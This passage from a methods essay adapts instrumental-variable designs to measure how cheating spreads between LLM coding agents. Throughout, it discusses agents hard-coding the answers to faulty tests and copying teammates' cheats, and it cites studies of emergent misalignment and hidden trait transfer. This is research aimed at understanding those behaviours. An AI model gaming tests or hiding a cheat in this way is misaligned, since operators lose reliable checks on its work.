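Suppose each model also affects ego by routes other than alter's cheating, and these direct effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across models. The difference between two models' direct effects then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the first stage is 0.50, this adds an error of about 0.14 to the estimated peer effect, however many agents take part. With ten models that often cheat and ten that rarely do, the error falls to about 0.045, provided the direct effects are unrelated to cheating and to one another.

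Models from one developer probably don't count as independent, because they share data and training methods. Five of Vaid's six commercial models came from OpenAI, and all five copied accepted cheats, while the sixth, Anthropic's Claude, did not. Comparing Claude with the others therefore also compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

### Operators do not choose models at random

Operators choose models for a reason, whereas chance determines which genes a child inherits from its parents. *State of AI* (2026) examines which models developers choose for which tasks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, and how prices and new releases affect their choices. Three of the most heavily used applications in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of the same service, were for coding. Matching models to tasks resembles population stratification, in which ancestry links genes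 to circumstances.

The instrument can show a peer effect that doesn't exist if operators choose models according to project difficulty. Suppose half of all projects are hard, and egos cheat on 40% of hard projects and 10% of easy ones, whatever their alters do. Operators use a cheating-prone model for the alter on 70% of hard projects but only 30% of easy ones. Egos paired with that model then cheat 31% of the time, and other egos 19%. If the alters' cheating rates differ by 40 percentage points between the two groups, the estimated peer effect is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, although the true effect is zero.

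Operators may also run a whole team on one model. Alter's model then predicts ego's behaviour because ego runs on it too, just as a sibling's genetic score carries information about one's own. The researcher can condition on ego's model by comparing only egos that run on the same one. But if no team mixes models, the alters of those egos all run on that model too, so there is no variation in alter's model to use.

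Randomly assigning models to positions in a team or network solves both problems. It also makes the reduced form useful in itself, because an operator can learn how replacing one agent's model would affect its teammates even without knowing how the effect reaches them.

Even with random assignment, an estimate for a later round includes influence from earlier rounds, because alter's weights, like a fixed gene, affect everything it does from the first contact onwards. The researcher can avoid this by measuring only the first exchange, or by clearing ego's memory and any shared files between rounds.

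### When ego responds to the model behind the text

Exclusion fails if ego treats the same behaviour differently depending on which model produced it.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open models. Each model answered questions after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. When the peers were unlabelled, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, not a statistically significant rise. When they were labelled as GPT models, the rate fell significantly, to 6.9%. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the labels' effect.

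Such a difference can push the estimate above every true effect. Suppose ego runs on model A, and alters cheat 70% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B. A cheat raises ego's chance of cheating by 25 points if it comes from A and by 15 points if it comes from B. The estimate is

(0.70 × 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.29.

This is larger than both 0.25 and 0.15. The excess comes from alters that would cheat on either model, because changing their model changes how ego responds to cheating that would have happened anyway.

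Hiding model names may not be enough, because ego might still recognise text from its own model. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that results depend heavily on the task and on how the text is presented. Models tend to claim text they consider good, so a strong model can appear to recognise its own work when it is only recognising quality. But when models judged one text at a time, the researchers still estimated that 19 of 23 model set-ups did better than chance against an equally strong model.

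Studies of models as judges disagree on how much this matters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges had no significant preference for their own selections after controlling for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness, but explicit labels still biased the scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger preference for outputs that judges recognised as their own.

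An experiment by St. Amand and colleagues gives the best evidence that recognition itself can change a model's preferences. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. When it then acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher on average. The effect was weaker when they trained Qwen to claim a GPT-OSS model's text.

These studies all measure how models judge or answer, not whether they copy a teammate's exploit. A cautious design would hide the model names and run ego on a model from a different family than either alter's. Ego could still prefer one alter's style to the other's, but not because it shared a model family with that alter.

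### When an honest model also reports the test

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is harder to avoid. In Vaid's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 refrained from cheating and also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. If alter runs on Claude, ego may see it report the test as well as refrain from cheating, and warnings from honest agents can sharply reduce cheating.

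Let π be the first stage, the rise in alter's chance of cheating when a cheating-prone model replaces Claude. Let b be the effect of alter's cheating on ego, compared with an honest submission that fails without a report, and let δ be the effect of the replacement on ego by all other routes. Then

reduced form = b·π + δ  
Wald ratio = b + δ/π.

Suppose the replacement model cheats half the time and otherwise fails without a report, so π is 0.50. Suppose also that b is 0.30, and that losing Claude's reports raises ego's chance of cheating by 10 points. The estimate is

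0.30 + 0.10/0.50 = 0.50.

More agents would make this estimate more precise but not closer to 0.30. A model that cheats more often would increase π and reduce the bias if δ stayed the same. But models that differ more in cheating may well differ more in other ways.

The formula also shows how much a conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction. The reduced form here is 0.25, so if the researcher can argue that δ lies between 0 and 0.15, the peer effect lies between 0.20 and 0.50. If δ could be as large as 0.25, the data are consistent with no peer effect.

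The size of δ depends on where the report appears. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, a note above the honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note). Showing ego only alter's code would remove most reports, but failed honest code also affects behaviour. In a third experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those shown an empty record.

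Researchers could test for such routes by giving alter a problem on which no model cheats, perhaps the one that never led to cheating in Vaid's networks, and then giving ego a problem that tempts agents to cheat. Alter's model would not affect whether alter cheats, so any difference between egos would have to come from something else, such as reports. The test would measure δ for alter's problem, which may differ from δ when alter is tempted to cheat.

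### Fine-tuned variants

A researcher could make two variants of one model that differ only in their tendency to cheat, instead of comparing Claude with a GPT model. Fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples, can produce such variants, and Hu and colleagues have already trained open models to cheat. The variants would share most of their knowledge and style, so fewer differences could affect ego directly.

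But fine-tuning rarely changes only one trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised or lowered individual traits from a list of 24, such as cooperation and power-seeking, and measured how the others changed. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on three models. The other traits moved on average about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio 0.27). One surprising side effect was that training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

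In the bias formula, π is now the change in the target trait and δ is the total effect of the side effects on ego. Suppose one unit of cheating raises ego's cheating by 0.30 units, and fine-tuning also shifts another trait by 0.27 units, each of which raises ego's cheating by 0.20. The estimate becomes 0.30 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.354. With five such traits, all with effects in the same direction, the estimate would be 0.57, nearly double the true effect of 0.30. Effects in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

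Hunter and colleagues also found that training changed models in some of the same ways regardless of which trait it targeted. A cheating variant should therefore be compared with a variant that had the same amount of training on something unrelated, rather than with the original model, so that these shared changes largely cancel out.

A researcher could also make one cheating variant by fine-tuning on examples and another by reinforcement learning. Side effects from the two methods were only moderately correlated (0.42), compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning on different models. If both variants gave a similar peer effect, side effects would be a less likely explanation, though both methods could still share a side effect that produces the result.

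Stopping the training early may help too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, finance or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from other domains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models and found that such broad misbehaviour emerges late, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. In 67% of cases with medical data, stopping early kept models from becoming less truthful in general. The researcher would still need to measure other behaviours before using a variant as an instrument.

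### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a fixed vector to its internal activations to make a behaviour stronger or weaker. The researcher can turn steering on or off at random for each session, so the effect of alter's model varies over alter's history with ego. This is a considerable advantage over genes and fine-tuned variants, although it requires access to the model's activations.

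Exclusion remains the weak point. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three open models and measured 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. The most common side effect was a shift between detailed and terse answers, which ego could easily notice.

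Strong steering can also damage the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. An ego that reads garbled work may, for reasons unrelated to cheating, ignore it or lower its own standards. Ong and colleagues avoided steering strengths that produced garbled text, but the side effects remained.

These side effects are at least partly predictable. Ong and colleagues' method, which doesn't require steering the model, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A researcher could use these predictions to choose among vectors that increase cheating, then check alter's actual output for the behaviours most likely to influence ego.

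### Model updates, and the switch on Chirper.ai

A model update changes an alter's "gene" during the relationship. If operators update some alters before others, a researcher can compare changes in their egos' behaviour, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between the pairs. The table gives an invented example in which all egos keep the same model.

| | Alters who cheat, before and after | Egos who cheat, before and after |
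|---|---|---|
| Alter updated | 40% → 10% | 20% → 13% |
| Alter not yet updated | 40% → 38% | 20% → 19% |

Cheating fell by 28 points more among updated alters than among alters not yet updated, and by 6 points more among the egos of updated alters than among the other egos. The estimated peer effect is 6/28, or about 0.21.

The order of the updates should be random. Otherwise, operators may start with the agents that have trouble with their tasks, and the same trouble may affect the egos. The update must also change little besides how much the alter cheats, which is unlikely when a developer replaces the whole model. Like weather, such a replacement is a better instrument for the alter's behaviour in general than for any single behaviour.

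OpenRouter allows a briefer change of model, because developers can name a fallback for specified circumstances. If alter's provider fails, alter can keep working on another model, so ego doesn't lose alter's posts as it would in an outage. Ego would have to use an unaffected provider, and the researcher would need a log of which model produced each post.

Chirper.ai's move from OpenAI's GPT models to open-source ones around July 2023 may be hard to use as a test case, because *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* does not indicate that some agents moved before others. If they all moved together, the week effects would absorb the average change in language, and there would be no group that had not yet moved for comparison.

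The switch could also have changed who followed whom. The agents' early preference for accounts with similar gendered language was no longer detectable in weeks 9–16, which include July. The existing instrument was also weakest in those weeks. The network was still young, so the model change may not have caused either result. A study of the switch should still use the follow ties as they stood beforehand.

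The record of which model ran when is unreliable in any case. According to the study's appendix, the platform "primarily used Claude 3.7" during the study period, but the data end in April 2024 and Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7 until February 2025. The service also drew on a large pool of models, according to the appendix, so even a correct date for the switch would not identify the model behind a particular post. If Chirper had chosen each post's model at random from the pool and logged it, that random choice would have been a much better instrument than the July switch.

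### When agents train on each other's outputs

These designs all assume that ego's weights stay fixed. If a developer trains ego on alter's outputs, a trait can also spread through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is more likely than before to name the cat, although its training data never mention cats.

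Cloud and colleagues explain this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, a small change in weights, Δ, gives the teacher its trait. A matrix J records how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η·JᵀJ·Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

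η·ΔᵀJᵀJ·Δ = η·|J·Δ|²,

which cannot be negative. Learning to imitate the numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects too. The argument does not carry over to a student with different starting weights, in which the same change could have quite different effects.

The newest evidence shows that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. For these students, the last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, compared with matched controls.

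| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models. In all four cases, more students beat every control than chance would produce.

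Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Transfer through numbers between different underlying models therefore seems possible but usually weak.

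Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within one model. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually needed the same system prompt in training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the add-on is not essential. The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student based on a different model did not.

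In a study of peer effects, training ego on alter's outputs violates the exclusion restriction in a way that is hard to detect. Alter's model could affect ego through ordinary-looking text even if the researcher had removed every instance of cheating from it. The strength of this effect would also depend on whether alter and ego share a base model, so two fine-tuned variants of the same model, otherwise the most promising comparison, would be the most exposed to it.

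If alter also trains on ego's outputs, its model is no longer fixed before contact, and the reflection problem returns. Earlier training can also make a trait seem to have spread between agents when it hasn't. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, so two agents may share a trait before they meet, much as people with common ancestry share genes.

The simplest protection is to keep all weights fixed during the study. If a platform retrains its agents on one another's posts, researchers would need a record of whose posts went into each training run, including posts that show no sign of the behaviour.

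## Random private instructions and sampling randomness

Giving alter a new model changes many of its behaviours at once, usually for as long as alter knows ego. Changing a single sentence in alter's private instructions has a much smaller effect, and software can replace that sentence every round. The invented experiment in which a private line tempted half of the alters to cheat is the simplest version of this design. No published study appears to have randomly chosen a new line every round and used it as an instrument, so the fuller version below is a proposal with invented numbers.

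### From a coin toss to an estimate

The researcher pairs agents at random, and each pair works for several rounds. In every round, one agent (the alter) solves a programming problem that has a faulty test, and the other (the ego) reads the result before solving a different problem.

1. Before the run, choose one behaviour and a rule for scoring it. Here, code counts as cheating if it returns the faulty test's wrong answer for that one input.
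2. Write two lines of similar length and tone. The active line tells alter that the client mainly cares whether the visible tests pass. The comparison line tells alter that the client mainly cares whether file names stay the same.
3. At the start of each round, have software toss a coin for every alter, insert the line that the coin selects and delete the previous one.
4. Let alter finish. Show ego alter's code and messages, but not its instructions, and let ego do its own task.
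5. Score both agents' code with graders that do not know which line alter received.
6. Divide the reduced form by the first stage.

With the earlier figures, the active line raises alters' cheating from 10% to 50% and egos' from 12% to 20%, so the estimate is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. The comparison group also receives a line because any extra line may change how alters write. The groups then differ only in what their line is about.

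Ego never sees the line, which helps with exclusion. Eckles and colleagues also recommend a minimal nudge, one that alter hardly notices.

### Why the line should change every round

Suppose half of ego's response to alter carries over to the next round. If alter keeps the active line for rounds 1 and 2, ego's cheating in round 2 reflects alter's cheating in both.

| Egos' extra cheating in round 2 | Same line in both rounds | New line each round |
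|---|---|---|
| Response to alter in round 2 | 8 points | 8 points |
| Carried over from round 1 | 4 points | 0 points |
| Reduced form | 12 points | 8 points |
| Divided by the first stage (0.40) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the permanent line, the estimate is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. In later rounds it would keep rising, towards 0.20 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.40. With redrawing, half of the alters in each round 2 group, with or without the active line, also had it in round 1. The carried-over response is therefore the same on average in both groups and cancels when they are compared. In Framingham, gene expression that varies with age was supposed to serve the same purpose as redrawing, but it hardly varied independently from one exam to the next.

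Redrawing also lets the researcher measure carry-over. Comparing egos in round 2 by alter's round 1 line gives a difference of 4 points, or 0.10 for each cheating alter. This comparison works only if the old line no longer affects alter, so the researcher should clear alter's memory between rounds. If some alters remember the old line and keep cheating, the first stage for the new line may shrink, but the estimate for the current round stays valid because the new line is still random.

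Experiments with people have the same limit. In the Honduran village experiments, the traits used as instruments hardly changed while a group stayed together, so the regression could not also include a separate baseline for each person. To study responses to the previous round's contributions, the researchers instead used an instrument that varied over time.

Extra rounds add more information when the line is redrawn each round. Each round then has its own random draw, so ten rounds give roughly as much information about the current round's effect as ten times as many pairs would. With a permanent line, ten rounds are repeated observations of the result of a single draw.

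### How many agents the design needs

With 500 independent pairs in each group and 16% of egos cheating overall, the standard error of the reduced form in one round is

√(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 / 500) = 0.023.

Dividing by the first stage gives the approximate standard error of the peer effect. This is about 0.06 if the line changes alters' cheating by 40 points, and 0.46 if the change is 5 points. In the first case, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.09 to 0.31. In the second, it runs from about −0.7 to 1.1, which is too wide to be useful. A researcher with a 5-point first stage would need 64 times as many pairs, or 32,000 in each group, to get the same precision as with a 40-point one.

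The need for a strong first stage conflicts with the advice to keep the nudge minimal. A blunt instruction to cheat would give a strong first stage but would probably change alter's messages too. With agents, researchers can try dozens of wordings in a pilot study and choose one that changes cheating a lot but other behaviour little. They should leave the pilot data out of the final estimate.

The calculation assumes separate pairs, and 1,000 egos in one network are not equivalent to 1,000 such pairs. If ten egos read each alter, the 1,000 egos depend on only 100 coin tosses. Eckles and colleagues suggest encouraging alter to direct a behaviour at one particular ego, which gives every ego its own toss. In their simulations, this reduced standard errors by 20% to more than 90%. If alter writes a separate reply to each ego, software could choose an instruction line at random for each one.

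Agents that interact also come to share a history. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. Some groups talked for 30 rounds and others did not talk. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Answers moved by about 0.9 points more, in total across five traits, in the groups that talked than in those that did not.

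This result alone does not show that the agents became dependent on one another. Agents that made the same number of model calls but wrote only to themselves moved by about 0.7 points more than the silent groups. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant. The better measure of dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which shows how much more alike agents are within a group than across groups. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.08 and 0.13. With m agents per group, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent agents by the factor

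1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

For eight agents and ρ = 0.13, the design effect is 1.91, so they provide about as much information as four independent agents. If ρ were the same in a network of 100 agents, they would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend counting each interacting population as one observation.

That penalty applies in full when the researcher compares whole networks, such as talking groups with silent ones. If software draws each alter's line separately within a network, the researcher can compare egos in the same network and round, which removes the influences they all share. This comparison does not stop one alter's line from affecting other alters' egos.

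### When one alter's line reaches other egos

Statisticians call it interference when an ego's behaviour also depends on other egos' alters, for example through a shared library. Suppose that an ego's chance of cheating rises by 20 percentage points when its own alter cheats, and by a further 10 points as the proportion of cheats in the library goes from zero to 100%. Egos with and without a nudged alter see almost the same library, so comparing them gives an effect of 20 points. But if every alter switched from honesty to cheating, the library would change too, and egos' cheating would rise by 30 points.

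*Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* defines the total treatment effect as the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. It has two parts, the direct effect of an agent's own treatment and the peer effect of everyone else's treatment. To detect the library's influence, the researcher could also randomise the share of alters that receive the active line, for example 25% in some networks and 75% in others. Alters would cheat 20% of the time in the first set of networks and 40% in the second. Among egos whose own alter had the comparison line, cheating would be 2 percentage points higher in the second set. Detecting such a small difference would require very many networks.

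Overman and colleagues offer a method that does not require knowing who reads whom. It randomly reassigns the treatment for every account in every round, then fits an equation in which average behaviour depends on the share of accounts treated and on average behaviour in the previous round. It uses this equation to project what would happen if every account or no account received the treatment. The method assumes a very large population in which each account has only a small influence on any other, so it suits a platform better than a team of four coding agents. It estimates the effect of the instruction on the whole system, not the effect of one agent's cheating on another.

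Estimating the effect of cheating itself takes further assumptions, because an instruction can change whether other agents cheat, and their cheating can change what ego does. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* simplifies the problem by assuming personalised encouragement, meaning that a nudge changes only whether its recipient adopts the behaviour. Without a restriction like this, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of nudges in a group of ten agents could have a different effect.

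*Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) allows both kinds of spread but makes two other assumptions. The first is that nudging an agent's peers never makes that agent less likely to adopt the behaviour. This would fail in a swarm where some agents react to cheating by policing it. The second is that a line that doesn't change its recipient's behaviour doesn't change whether anyone else adopts the behaviour either. This would fail if an alter received a line and stayed honest, but told its teammates that the client only cares about tests.

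A behaviour that agents never show without an instruction would make the analysis easier. According to *Unobserved Heterogeneous Spillover Effects in Instrumental Variable Models* (2025), exact estimates from a yes-or-no instrument require that at least one side of the comparison complies fully. Cheating does not meet this condition, since 10% of alters cheat without the active line and 50% of alters stay honest with it. A harmless habit such as naming variables after rivers might meet it, so it would be sensible for a first study. But egos may not copy a naming habit as readily as they copy cheating.

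Researchers can check methods like these on agents by running the same population again under another treatment. Such checks are rarely possible with people, because each real experiment happens only once. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) built a simulated network of 20,000 agents with follow ties taken from Twitter. Before a simulated election, the agents received no message, a plain reminder to vote, or a reminder that showed which of the accounts they followed intended to vote. The social reminder raised turnout more than the plain one and also affected agents that had not received it, through their friends. In such a simulator, a researcher can run one version where every alter has the active line and another where none does. The difference, averaged over repeated runs, is the true total effect, and researchers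 can test any method against it. This takes considerable computation. Shirani and Bayati needed more than 3 million model calls for five repetitions.

### How a private line can leak

Even if alter never quotes the line, the line might lead it to mention that this client is relaxed about quality, write in a hurried tone, or leave out comments and error handling. Ego could lower its own standards in response to any of these, even if alter does not cheat. Exclusion would then fail, as it partly did in the prompt experiment by Smith, Guo and colleagues.

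An encouragement can have such effects even if the recipient does not do what it encourages. Eckles and colleagues discuss an experiment by Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez in which randomly chosen employees were encouraged to attend a fair about retirement benefits. Enrolment in a retirement plan also changed among these employees' coworkers, but the encouragement may have made people talk more about pensions whether or not they went to the fair. If so, dividing the change in coworkers' enrolment by attendance would overstate the effect of a coworker's attendance.

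Broad instructions are riskier than narrow ones. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) discusses a field experiment on whether university students' personalities change in response to their peers'. A regression on peers' initial personalities combines the effect of those personalities with the effect of how they later changed. Telling alter to be ambitious would create the same problem, because ambition could affect ego in many ways other than through alter's cheating.

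In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that private information in a model's instructions slightly changes the probabilities of the words it writes on unrelated tasks, even when the model has been told to keep the information secret. Alter's text could therefore carry a statistical trace of the active line that a human reader would not see. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether such a trace changes another agent's behaviour. The trace was largely specific to the model that produced it, so running ego on a different model from alter should reduce the risk. The weights of both agents should also stay fixed, to rule out subliminal learning.

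### Rerunning ego with the cheat hidden

A researcher can save the whole system just before ego reads alter's work, replace alter's code with an honest solution that is the same in both groups, leave alter's messages visible, and have ego do its task again. If alter's line still predicts whether ego cheats, the line is affecting ego through something other than the code. Studies that use genes as instruments can't run this kind of test, because a researcher can't rerun a friendship with one friend's weight hidden.

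The researcher has to rerun everything after the replacement, not just edit the log of the original run, because ego's later actions were responses to the original code. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games between agents, where changing a move changes the history on which every later decision is based.

Suppose the active line raises egos' cheating by 8 points in the normal run and by 2 points in the masked run. If the leak has the same effect whether or not the cheat is visible, the corrected estimate is

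(0.08 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 0.15.

A masked difference of zero would be reassuring, but with 500 pairs in each group its standard error would again be about 2.3 points. The data would still be consistent with a leak of 4.5 points, more than half of the original 8. Running each ego ten times from its saved state would average out ego's own random variation but not differences between tasks, so both groups should work on the same tasks.

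Alter's messages complicate the test. An alter that cheated may report that it "hard-coded the failing case", and masking the code doesn't remove that message. If ego reacts to the message, it is reacting to alter's cheating, which is not a leak. To separate this reaction from a leak, the researcher can keep the private line but put the same honest code in alter's workspace in both groups before alter writes any messages. Alter then describes that work. Any systematic difference between the two groups' messages must now come from the line, although some alters may notice that the code isn't theirs.

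Masking the whole submission also hides any leak through code quality. To test for such a leak, the researcher could give alters a task on which none of them cheats, as with model variants, and check whether the line still affects ego. This test would still miss some leaks. For example, a confident tone might have no effect alone but make ego more willing to copy a cheat that it can see.

### What *Contagion Networks* measured

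The nearest existing example of assigning private instructions to study spread is *Contagion Networks*, in which Liu (2026) gave three copies of DeepSeek-chat different, lasting prompts for judging other agents' answers. One favoured step-by-step reasoning, one favoured evidence and one was neutral.

In each round, the target agent wrote two answers using strategies drawn from a list of five, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. The evaluator replied only "A" or "B". A program then multiplied the winning strategy's weight by 1.08 and the losing strategy's by 0.96, and rescaled the five weights to add up to 1. These weights determined how often the target used each strategy. After 20 rounds, Liu calculated

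γ = |weights after − weights before| / |weights before|,

where the bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The first version of the paper reported coefficients from 0.157 to 0.352, and the revised version gives averages from 0.143 to 0.304. A coefficient of 0.157 means that the target's weights moved by a distance equal to 15.7% of their original length.

The coefficient does not measure direction, so it would be the same if the target had moved away from the evaluator's favourite strategy. It is positive whenever the weights change, and chance alone produces values of this size. If the five weights start equal, one verdict between two different strategies moves the weight vector by about 3.9% of its length. After 20 coin-flip verdicts, the vector is typically about √20 × 3.9%, or 17%, from where it started.

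As a control, Liu used coin-flip evaluators and obtained an average of 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real ones (p = 0.589). Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real evaluators (p = 0.180). Neither comparison shows that the evaluators' preferences spread. Coin flips even met the paper's condition for a network-wide cascade, because any set of positive coefficients meets it.

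In a single run with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, neutral prompts gave a larger average coefficient than assigned profiles (0.247 against 0.151). Liu concludes that tendencies built into the models drive contagion more than prompts do. But weights also move further when verdicts are consistent, so the coefficient may have been larger because the neutral evaluators were more consistent.

The design has a clear advantage because an evaluator that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot reveal its profile through tone or code quality. However, there is no response to estimate, because the program fixes the target's response in advance. A win raises a strategy's weight from 0.200 to 0.214 regardless of how the target interprets the verdict.

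A version of the experiment that used the evaluator's profile as an instrument would have software redraw the profile at random every round, and would let the target read the verdicts and choose its own strategy. The first stage would be the profile's effect on how often the evaluator prefers step-by-step answers, and the reduced form would be its effect on how often the target then reasons step by step. Both effects can be positive or negative, so random drift would average out to zero.

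### When chance decides what alter does

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random number then selects one. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats this process as a causal model in which each token depends on the earlier tokens and on an external random number. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the inputs determine the distribution of the output. If two copies of alter are in the same state and only one cheats, the random numbers must have caused the difference. Those numbers are unrelated to ego, so they already randomise alter's action and the researcher needs no instrument.

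Suppose a researcher saves alter's state and runs it 200 times. Alter cheats in 60 runs and stays honest in the other 140, and a fresh ego reads the result of each run. If 27% of egos cheat after alter cheats and 7% cheat after alter stays honest, the effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. Getting the same precision with the private instruction took 1,000 pairs, because the instruction changed the behaviour of only 40% of alters. But the 200 runs all start from one situation, and a general estimate would need many situations.

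Pooling different situations brings back the original problem unless the researcher accounts for alter's chance of cheating in each. Suppose alters cheat 60% of the time on hard tasks and 10% on easy ones, while egos cheat 40% and 10% of the time, with no influence between them. If half of the tasks are hard, egos cheat 36% of the time after a cheating alter and 19% after an honest one. The gap exists only because cheating alters were more likely than honest ones to have had hard tasks.

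The researcher can correct this using the known action probabilities, by counting each cheating alter 1/p times and each honest alter 1/(1 − p) times, where p is the chance of cheating in that alter's state. Hard and easy tasks then carry equal weight in both groups, egos cheat 25% of the time in each, and the false effect disappears. States where p is close to 0 or 1 are less useful. If p = 0.01, for example, each cheating alter counts 100 times, so one unusual ego could dominate the result.

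When alter chooses between two single-token answers, the researcher can compute p exactly if the model is open. Cheating on a coding task may take hundreds of tokens, and many different programs count as cheating, so the researcher has to estimate p by running alter repeatedly from the same state. If alter cheats in 60 of 200 runs, the estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03.

Many models also reason before they act, often in text that other agents cannot see. Alter's chance of cheating might be 0.30 before the reasoning starts, but by the end it may be 0.99 or 0.01, which leaves almost no chance variation. The researcher should therefore use the probability from before the reasoning. The comparison is just as random when the reasoning is hidden, because the reasoning also depends on random numbers.

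The reasoning that leads alter to cheat may also lead it to write a shorter message or complain about the test, so comparing cheating runs with honest ones measures ego's response to everything that differs between them. To measure the effect of the code alone, the researcher can show ego only the code. To learn how much the messages matter, the researcher can swap them between runs that start from the same state, so that some egos see a cheat with messages from an honest run and others see honest code with messages from a cheating run. A few of these combinations will be implausible, for example when a message describes code that is no longer there.

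Alter and ego should have different seeds (the numbers that start their random sequences). With the same seed, two copies given the same task may make identical choices, which would look like perfect imitation. The sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, must also be above zero. At the usual temperature, Zheng and colleagues' agents gave noticeably different answers when they repeated a questionnaire, even without a brief or any interaction. At zero, agents that had a brief but no interaction gave exactly the same answers both times.

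Identical states are rare outside an experiment. Each agent in the DeepMind swarm had its own persona and history, so researchers would need saved states to restart from. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to study this way. If alter cheats once in 1,000 runs, collecting 60 cheats takes about 60,000 runs. A private instruction that makes cheating more common provides the variation in fewer runs.
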